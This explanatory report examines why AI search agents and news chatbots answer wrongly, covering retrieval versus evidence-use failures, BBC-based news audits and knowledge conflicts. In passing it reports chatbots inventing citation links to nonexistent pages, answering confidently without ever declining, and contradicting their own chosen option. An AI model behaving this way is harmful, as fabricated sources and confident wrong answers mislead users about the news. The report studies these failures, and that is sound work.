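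Some of the utilization gaps may be formatting problems. About a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers were spelled much like the right one, and the researchers treat these as correct content in the wrong form. But their test is loose enough to count the years 1845 and 1846 as a formatting difference, because it rates them 75% similar.

To check the results outside a fixed collection, the researchers ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial search engine on the open web. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors. GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate, at 64.0%, with the fewest tool calls. The open web has no labelled gold documents, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to settle the question. This standard is stricter than finding one gold document and counts some partial finds as retrieval gaps, so it may explain as much of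 the higher share as the switch to the open web does.

### Same engine, different queries

All six agents used the same retriever, but their gold recall ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. The agents wrote the queries and decided when to stop, so the difference of almost 27 points has to come from them. Adjusting for gold recall removed 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, so the stronger agents seem to have done better largely by finding more.

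The study can show that queries matter, but it used the same search engine throughout, so it doesn't justify its conclusion that retrieval gaps are a failure of queries and not of the retriever. Hsu and colleagues greatly raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same benchmark just by changing BM25's settings. GLM 5.1 still missed 21% of the gold documents, and a better engine might have found some of them with the same queries.

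How much the search engine matters depends partly on how long the agent keeps searching. *SAGE* (2026) tested an agent called SearchR1-32B that ran only 1.1 to 1.2 searches per question. It rarely rephrased a query, so its results depended mainly on its first query and the retriever, and BM25 clearly beat the embedding retrievers on questions with short answers. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six embedding models in an agent that took more than 60 steps per question, and accuracy stayed between 34.6% and 38.0%. An agent that keeps rephrasing can make up for some of a retriever's weaknesses, but the narrow range may also reflect that these six retrievers were more alike than BM25 and an embedding model are.

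Extra searches don't always help. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested agents on finding papers that could inspire new research. About half of the correct papers never appeared in an agent's searches. Of those that did, about two thirds came from the first search, which used the request as written. The agents' own follow-up queries added few.

Some misses come from a poor match between query and engine. *AgentIR* (2026) points out that a query often leaves out much of what the searcher wants. The agent may have spent a paragraph working out that it needs a 2002 conference programme, but the retriever receives none of that reasoning. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) proposes translating agents' web-style queries into ordinary questions before retrieval. If the translated query finds the missing page, it is hard to say whether the original query or the retriever was at fault.

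### A wrong start

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the bird that represents a place, with clues about a capital's buildings, population growth and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the place was outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 went through American states one at a time and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. The two agents ran almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37. On another question, Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches based on guesses without success, while GLM 5.1 identified the key person and finished in 37.

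Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured how often failures result from a bad start. They sampled 300 problems from each of several benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 and human experts labelled each failed run by the earliest error from which it never recovered. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began with the choice of search direction. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general-purpose assistants, the figure was about 6%, and more failures came when the agent put its evidence together.

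The questions probably explain much of this difference. BrowseComp's clues offer many reasonable places to start a search. When Zhou and colleagues ran an agent five times on the same question, the average overlap between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA, the overlap stayed above 0.54.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using different labels and GPT-5 as the judge. Ineffective queries were the main problem in 47 of about 100 BrowseComp tasks for one model and 41 for another, but in only 3 GAIA tasks for each. On GAIA, GPT-5-mini's most common failure was stopping too early, in 41 tasks. The six-agent results therefore apply best to puzzles with many indirect clues, and less well to questions about a train time or a drug's side effects, where the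 user has already supplied most of a good query.

A bad starting belief also affects what the agent accepts later. *DeepRewind* (2026) started a GPT-4o research agent with the least plausible of five competing beliefs. Later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions the agent had accepted along the way.

Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent early mistakes by having the agent write up to five hypotheses, search each one separately and compare the evidence before choosing. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0% with the same search tools. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%, so most of the gain came from making several attempts. The hypotheses mainly reduced the number of tool calls. With another model, Kimi K2.5, the method used about 133 per question, compared with about 205 for five full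 runs.

### Found but never opened

Even after a successful search, the agent still has to choose the right page from the list of results. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, show how much can go wrong at this step. Each of their 540 questions describes a scientific paper that the agent has to identify. In one condition, they told the agent to search with the full question, word for word. In another, it wrote short keyword queries for the same index.

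| Outcome (of 540 questions) | Full question as query | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, paper never appeared | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, paper appeared but agent never looked inside | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, agent looked inside | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries removed 269 of the failures in which the right paper never appeared in the results, but produced only 37 more correct answers. In most of the other cases, the agent now saw the paper but ignored it. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent failed to look inside it 47% of the time. Li and Zhao had added the target papers to the index, which probably made them easier to find than they would be elsewhere. They also could not confirm that the provider had served exactly the same model throughout.

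Forcing the agent to read more didn't improve its accuracy. In another condition, it had to look inside an unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27% more look-ups than with keyword queries alone, but most of the extra ones were in papers other than the right one. It examined the right paper on 199 questions instead of 191, and its accuracy stayed at 24.6%.

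*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* more directly separates finding a source from opening it, by intervening at each step. When the researchers placed a gold page at the top of each agent's first search results, the two agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though the Nemotron gain could be due to chance. Putting the decisive passage straight into the model's input raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. For Qwen3.5, perfect ranking on the first search therefore produced well under half the gain from supplying the passage directly. These tests covered only about 25 questions per agent, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

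In 19 of 51 runs that began with the decisive passage in its input, Nemotron also kept searching until it reached the limit and then gave no answer. In a separate test on 100 questions, both agents received 20 results per search instead of five. Gold recall rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

The model chooses which page to open, but its choice depends on what the search engine displays. When Wang and colleagues removed a 25-word extract from each search result and left the ranking unchanged, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three sets of questions. They also sorted failures by whether the agent never found a gold page, found one without opening it, or opened one and still answered wrongly. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent failed to find a gold page on 43% to 47% of all questions. On two sets of Wikipedia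 questions, it opened a gold page and still answered wrongly on 48% to 60%. The Wikipedia figures are probably too high, because the scoring required an exact match and rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

### Why another study blames the model

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SearchAuditor* that the main bottleneck is using evidence rather than finding it, nearly the opposite of the six-agent study's conclusion. They examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on five benchmarks and attributed only 22.8% to missing evidence. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that fitted only some of the clues.

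Their own figures leave room for doubt, because the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. Even among the runs where they blamed the handling of candidates, it appeared in only 35.6%. The true shares are higher, since the text can give an answer in other words or the answer may have to be calculated. Still, many of these agents had probably never found the decisive page, which the six-agent study would have recorded as a retrieval gap.

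Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies assign blame. Liang and colleagues gave each run one cause, the earliest decisive error. If an agent settles on Uttarakhand and so never looks up Idaho, they could call that a mishandled candidate. Zhou and colleagues would call it a failure of exploration, and the six-agent study would call it a retrieval gap if no gold document had appeared. All three descriptions can be correct for the same run. Liang and colleagues also kept only runs whose error an annotator could identify from the record, which may have excluded some runs that found nothing relevant.

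Their data do support one prediction of the formula, that as agents find more evidence, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from how they use it. Missing evidence explained 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that searched least, and 16% to 19% for those that searched most.

### Searching in circles

More searching has limited value. In the six-agent study, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new evidence, and runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The extra length is probably more a symptom of failure than a cause, since an agent that has found its answer can stop. The usual problem was a new query that found nothing useful. Near-identical consecutive queries were rare except in gpt-oss-120b, where they made up 5.0% of moves.

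Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, found the same pattern in seven agents. Recall rose quickly and then levelled off, and later searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already retrieved. They added a controller, a second model that tracks how many results are new and how many of the question's requirements the agent has met. The controller can let the agent continue, write a different query for it, or tell it to answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agents ran 14 fewer searches on average and gained 3 points of accuracy. Tongyi DeepResearch improved most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, while its searches fell from 78 to 34 per question.

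The controller ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so weaker agents may have gained from a stronger model's queries. But two agents that already ran on Sonnet 4.5 also improved, by about 3.5 points each. Their search engine and model had not changed, so the gain came from better control of the search.

### What "retrieval quality" can mean

When a system searches once with the user's own words, retrieval quality mostly means how well the engine ranks documents for a given query. When a model writes the queries, the term can also mean how often the model and engine together find decisive evidence. The *r* in the formula measures this combined performance, so a company that reports a higher *r* has not shown whether its model or its engine improved.

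Engineers can compare engines by saving an agent's queries and running them through each one. This is fair for a single query but not for a series, because the agent would have written different later queries after seeing different results. They can compare models by using the same engine for all of them, as the six-agent study did, but the ranking may change with an engine that suits another style of query. Neither test cleanly separates the model's share of *r* from the engine's. A full comparison would run every model with every engine and record separately which pages the engine returned, which the agent opened and what it answered.

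The claim that retrieval limits truthfulness can mean that agents often fail because they never found the decisive evidence. The six-agent study supports this for difficult questions with many clues. The claim can also mean that a better search engine would correct most of those failures. This is much less certain, because agents using the same engine differed widely in what they found and often ignored the right page when the engine returned it.

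## Why do commercial chatbots get news questions wrong?

Unlike the agents tested on BrowseComp-Plus, commercial chatbots search the live web through private systems that outsiders can't inspect. News is a useful test of these products because no model can learn today's events in training. The accuracy of their news answers also matters to more people each year. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

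In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news and attributed over 70% of the errors to retrieval. If that figure is right, retrieval may be the main limit on everyday questions as well as on difficult research puzzles.

### Same-day questions from the BBC

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (English), Afrique (French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The six chatbots answered in parallel, each using its own provider's web search.

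| Model | All questions | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Mean accuracy was 88.1%, and four of the six chatbots scored above 90%. These scores are high for events that the BBC had usually reported within the previous day, but the multiple-choice options helped. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and between 70% and 71% without them, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

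Answer options can help a model get a question right. When asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 never found the exact figure in the article. It calculated a rate of about 6.05 per 100 people from other figures it had found, then correctly chose the closest option, 6,240 per 100,000.

Turning off web search lowered accuracy on the US & Canada questions by 31 points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the others in between. Without search, the models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many questions concerned new developments in stories already covered in their training data, and the models could rule out unlikely answer options.

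Models do much worse on recent news when they have to answer in their own words. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies what they knew about Canadian news stories, with search off. For stories published after a model's training data ended, 11% of answers from the cheaper models and 7% from the more capable ones were accurate. These questions differ too much from the multiple-choice test for a direct comparison, but *c*, the chance of a right answer without decisive evidence, is probably far below 50% in ordinary use. The multiple-choice test therefore understates how much chatbots need search for news.

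### Sorting the errors

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers. Three language models sorted them into eight categories by majority vote.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing adequate | 581 | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in the wrong form | 137 | 9.2% |
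| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| The chatbot found the right source but misread it | 49 | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The claim of "over 70%" comes from adding the first two rows, which total 71.5%. Misreading is rare. In one error of form, GPT-5 chose option A and then explained that the answer was D.

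An example of the second row is a Hindi question about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a maritime news site. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they match the chatbot's source but not the article behind the question.

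GPT-5's answer is grounded, as the first section uses the term. It may also be untrue, but the study didn't check which figure is right. The question didn't mention the BBC, so it gave GPT-5 no reason to prefer the BBC's number.

### Does retrieval really cause 70% of the errors?

All three AI judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Two of the three agreed on another 36.1%, and a fixed order of priority decided the remaining 141 cases. Judges who disagreed only about which of the top two rows applied still agreed that retrieval had failed. Even if all 141 cases were wrongly in those two rows, the rows would still hold 62% of the errors. Mistakes that the judges shared are a bigger worry than their disagreements, because shared mistakes would look like agreement.

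The total also depends heavily on one weak model. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model included for reference, made about 650 of the 1,497 errors. Better chatbots can fail for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with less than 10% for each of the others.

A third problem is that the answer key follows one article, even where other sources may be more accurate. A BBC article put the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek* at about six million. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season, chose "five million" and was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that literal scoring can penalize a materially correct answer. They would accept any source that supported the article's figure, so a chatbot didn't have to find the BBC page.

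The label "retrieval" is harder to defend when the chatbot had the expected answer and chose another. The study's appendix prints eleven wrong answers as examples of failures in "retrieval and grounding", and in at least three of them the chatbot's own text contains the expected figure:

- Claude found two outlets that put the budget of a Canadian television show at under C$5 million per episode, as the BBC did. It answered C$3.6 million because another outlet had given $3.6 million, apparently in US dollars.
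- Gemini 3 Pro listed $240 billion, the BBC's figure for US tariff revenue, among several estimates and then chose $320 billion.
- Grok 4 wrote that a landowner in Florida had received five acres in 1813, which equals the BBC's 2.02 hectares. It answered with a second grant of 350 acres.

These look more like utilization gaps. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so three in eleven is not an estimate of how common the problem is, but the examples do show that the categories mix failures to find a figure with failures to choose the right one.

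The formula from the first section shows how much this matters, assuming for simplicity that every correct answer rested on good evidence. If both of the top two rows are failures to find evidence, perfect retrieval would have added about 8 points to mean accuracy, and perfect use of evidence about 3. If the chatbots had adequate evidence in all 490 "related source" cases and chose badly, perfect retrieval would have added only about 4 points, and perfect use about 7. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, but the published categories can't show where.

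Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that writing queries and selecting sources depend partly on the model. They couldn't see inside the providers' search systems, so they couldn't tell whether a missing page was absent from the index, ranked too low or ignored by the model. The study supports the claim that most chatbot errors occur before the model starts reading the right page, but it doesn't show that a better search engine would fix 70% of the errors.

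### The Hindi gap

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five news services. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots understand Hindi well enough but often fail to find the relevant Hindi article and instead use English coverage with different details.

The results with search turned off support the explanation that chatbots do worse on Hindi news questions because of a problem with Hindi search. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the Hindi questions and 58% of the English ones correctly, so it had no disadvantage in Hindi until it searched. Search added 31 percentage points in English but only 15 in Hindi. Chatbots from all four providers also tended to make similar wrong substitutions, as one would expect if they shared a problem with Hindi search.

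The evidence that English sources explain the Hindi gap is weaker. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. The chatbots also relied on English sources for Russian questions. English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of those citations, and the leading Russian outlet received 2.2%. Yet accuracy in Russian was 89.9%, close to the English score. Using English sources therefore can't explain the Hindi gap unless those sources cover the Hindi questions less well than the Russian ones.

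The chatbots may have done worse on Hindi questions partly because BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which they found harder in every language. Many of the Hindi failures concerned village-level incidents or statements by people whom English media rarely cover. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap between Hindi and the other languages but did not close it. Search engines may also index fewer pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or handle Hindi names poorly when they have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings, so someone searching from Delhi might get better results.

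### Blocked and licensed publishers

Law and business also affect what a chatbot can retrieve. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from their sites, but some crawlers ignore it. The BBC restricts AI crawlers this way and has threatened to sue the AI search company Perplexity for using its articles.

Every question in the study by Suzgun and colleagues came from a BBC article, but Claude never cited the BBC. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. The researchers suspect that Grok's provider, xAI, crawls websites more freely, which would have given Grok an advantage on this test. Claude still scored 90.4%, so most of the answers were available from other sources.

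In *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR found a similar split across 100 ordinary news queries. The BBC appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but in 36% of Perplexity's and about half of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers that don't want ChatGPT to use their content (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cites the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers.

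The *Guardian*, which licenses its articles to OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. It also appeared in 53% of Gemini's, so the OpenAI deal can't be the only reason it appears so often.

A chatbot that is blocked from one news page often reads about the same event on another. Bridgman and Owen asked chatbots with search turned on about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. The answers covered the content of free stories 70% of the time and paywalled stories 64% of the time. Coverage of paywalled stories was nearly as high mostly because another outlet had published a free version. Blocking probably removes more from the answers when a detail appears in only one outlet. Suzgun and colleagues asked about such details, and substitute sources are the most likely to give a different figure.

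A licensing deal with a publisher doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find the right article. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. OpenAI had a partnership that covered the *San Francisco Chronicle*, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from *National Geographic*, which blocked Perplexity's crawler and had no deal with the company. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News.

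### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news, so their questions can contain errors. Good search results won't correct an error unless the chatbot notices it. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one fact in each of 100 US & Canada questions and adding a sixth option for rejecting the question. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure of 53% came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot could find that figure in the article and still answer wrongly if it didn't check who had supplied the figure.

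The four chatbots in this test had scored 88% to 96% on unaltered questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro about 55%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Spotting a false premise in a question and answering the question correctly were partly separate skills. Claude spotted 78% of the false premises but often failed to find the true facts or chose a wrong option anyway. Grok spotted only 59% but had the highest score because its searches often found the correct information regardless. Better search would therefore help with some of these questions, but it wouldn't be enough for a chatbot that accepts the user's version of events and looks for details to match.

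The scoring is strict in places. One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false claim that he had died at 84, when it was his father who had died. GPT-5 replied that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. This is true but leaves the user believing that a living man is dead. The test was also small and only in English, and a language model wrote the errors, which may be harder or easier to catch than real users' mistakes.

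### What journalists have found

The eight tools the Tow Center tested answered more than 60% of its 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. The Tow Center chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, so the pages were easy to find. Search also can't explain all of the errors. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages, and the model is more likely to have invented links to nonexistent pages than to have found them through search. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and never declined to answer.

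EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a larger audit carried out a few months later. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Overall, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, including missing citations and cited pages that don't support the claim, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

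The 45% is compatible with the 88% accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues measured, because the broadcasters used older products, asked open questions, and also judged context and whether answers separated fact from opinion. Their prompts asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could lead to poor choices of source. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the quoted material.

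The chatbots did worst on fast-changing stories. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. But the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in its part of the audit.

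A newer audit comes closer to separating the effect of retrieval from that of the model. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) has asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months but doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. The objection about developer access also applies to Suzgun and colleagues.

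The second round of questions works like a natural experiment because fact checks had appeared online since the first. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window now corrected its answer. For an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Those two may not have found the fact check, or may have found it and disregarded it.

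## Why do models give wrong answers when the right evidence is in reach?

In August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website, but Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

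A live search like this one can't show how much of the error comes from the search results. The query contained Chriss's name and was limited to PayPal's site, so it may have returned mostly old pages. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, therefore ran a second experiment in which the right page was always available.

### The same ten results for every model

The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff any developer had reported for the tested models. The facts included deaths, drug warnings, company revenues and athletes' transfers. For 223 of them, the researchers saved a list of ten search results and gave the same list to seven model configurations. In 62 cases, an ordinary search had missed the page they used as the answer key, so they added it to the list. The models could open any saved page, but they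 got the same list however they worded a query.

The table shows how often each configuration answered without opening a page. It also gives accuracy on open questions, such as which club a footballer plays for, and on claim checks, which ask whether a statement is true.

| Configuration | Opened no page | Accuracy, open questions | Accuracy, claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
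| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 92.0% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% |

These scores are mostly good. Search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 percentage points, far more than the models lost by misusing the results. If a page counts as found once it appears in the list of results, *r* is 1 here and *u* is between 0.86 and 0.95 on open questions, so perfect use of the evidence would add 5 to 14 points. The percentages exclude cases where a model declined to commit to an answer, which raises the scores of cautious models. On the open questions, gpt-oss-20b has a higher percentage than GLM-5.3-Flash but gave only 165 correct answers, compared with 201.

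Most of the outdated answers came from models that had read only the snippets. Across all configurations, when the model opened no page, 6.4% of answers were out of date and 6.4% were contradicted by the model's own citation. When the model cited a page it had opened, those rates were 1.3% and 2.3%. Some of this difference probably reflects which models skip pages, since qwen3-8b, the smallest model, opened the fewest.

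Snippets are often enough to answer a question. They contained the current answer for about 90% of the revenue questions and the questions about deaths, but for only 8% of the drug-label questions. Sports questions were the worst case for models that read only the snippets. The current club appeared in the snippets for 72% of athletes and the former club for 70%, so many lists of snippets must have shown both. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were out of date.

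Giving a model the page directly is a better test of whether reading would have helped. On 50 false claims that named an athlete's former club, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to pick the page from a list of search results and none when the page was already in its input. It hadn't opened any page in those 14 cases. With the page supplied, errors fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for qwen3-8b, so qwen3-8b also had trouble with pages it had in full. Without any evidence, qwen3-8b had accepted only one of the 50 claims, probably because it was more likely to decline to judge. Search results seem to have made it more willing to give an answer, whether right or wrong.

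How much a model reads depends partly on the search tool it uses. Luna skipped the pages in 53.6% of cases with OpenAI's live search, compared with 9.9% with the saved results, but its accuracy on open questions was about the same (93.5% and 91.8%). The models in the saved-results test were also more likely to fail the prompts that Luna failed live, so the failures don't come only from one company's product. Luna is the only proprietary model in the study, and stronger ones may read more carefully.

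### Memory against the page

The outdated answers are one form of knowledge conflict, in which the text a model receives contradicts what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Earlier research seemed to disagree about which of the two models usually follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two influential experiments. In the first, from 2021, models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time, while in the second, from 2024, they adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time.

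Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap mainly to the documents. The 2021 experiment replaced a name in an existing passage, but the rest still fitted the original name. The 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the new answer, so nothing in them looked out of place.

His own experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and paired each with one sentence stating a false answer. When the models saw only the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When they answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models were less likely to adopt the false answer on subjects with more Wikipedia readers. Llama 4 Maverick switched to it in 84.6% of cases for the least-read subjects and 53.8% for the most-read. Telling the models to use their own knowledge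 also reduced the rate, to between 6% and 71%.

The models erred in these tests by following the text, but the same tendency produces correct answers when the text is true. In the first section's notation, a model that follows whatever text it is given has a high *u* and an *s* close to zero. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes this compliance from resolution, in which a model detects a conflict between the text and what it learned in training, then chooses between them. The rates above probably overstate compliance with web pages, because the false sentence was part of the user's message and the models had no other source.

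Even if models believe nearly anything they read, they may give outdated answers because the saved search results often contained both the old and the new value, such as a player's former and current clubs. In the claim checks, the user's question also stated the old value. The type of fact may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that the type of fact predicted resistance better than how well known its subject was. In Jeripity Venkata's set of mostly stable facts, popularity was the better predictor. If the first result holds widely, models most resist new text about the kind of fact they most need to look up.

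Walters and colleagues also looked inside three open models during such a conflict. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the previous layer's result. The logit lens is a technique that estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers gave the models a short list of facts that named a player's former club, with or without the player's current Wikipedia page, and tracked the scores of the former and current clubs from layer to layer.

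For the footballer Anthony Gordon, qwen3-8b answered Newcastle United without the page and Barcelona with it. The page raised Barcelona's score and lowered Newcastle's. When the same model failed on other players, the new club typically moved ahead in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the answer. The page had raised the new club's score but hadn't lowered the old club's enough. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b's failed cases, the old club stayed ahead throughout, and the page barely lowered its score.

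In these failures, the page still changed the model's internal scores, so the model did not simply ignore it. The evidence is limited, though, because Gemma failed only nine times. The prompt also stated the old club, so the conflict was partly between two pieces of text. The researchers observed the scores without altering them, so they can't show that weak suppression of the old answer causes the error.

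Other evidence suggests that models weigh sources fairly well once they have them. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection that still contained the passage with the true answer. They counted how often three versions of a small model gave up a previously correct answer for the false one. With eight false copies in the collection, this happened in 25% to 34% of cases when the model had retrieved the true passage, about the same as with one copy, and in 70% to 85% when it had not. The copies mainly crowded the true passage out of the results, which is a retrieval problem. But the models also have a problem using evidence, since they gave up a correct answer at least a quarter of the time even when they had retrieved the true passage.

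### True facts about a different question

A retrieved page can mislead even if everything on it is true. Someone might ask which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong one. A page that correctly names the film they first announced answers a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give that name to the error of carrying over such an answer without checking that it fits the question.

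Researchers rewrote benchmark questions so that each kept its subject and wording but had a different answer. They then added documents to the search results that contained the rewritten question and its true answer. The agents still had to answer the original question. Three models attempted 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with the added documents and three times without.

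Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Tongyi DeepResearch lost the most, dropping from 69.3% to 52.0% on a set of search questions called xbench, where it gave the neighbouring question's answer 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash started from a similar score, 74.3%, but lost only 3.3 points. The added documents appeared in the search results of every traced run, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only two. Opening fewer pages seems to have protected Gemini here but was associated with more errors in the study by Walters and colleagues, so which pages a model opens probably matters more than how many.

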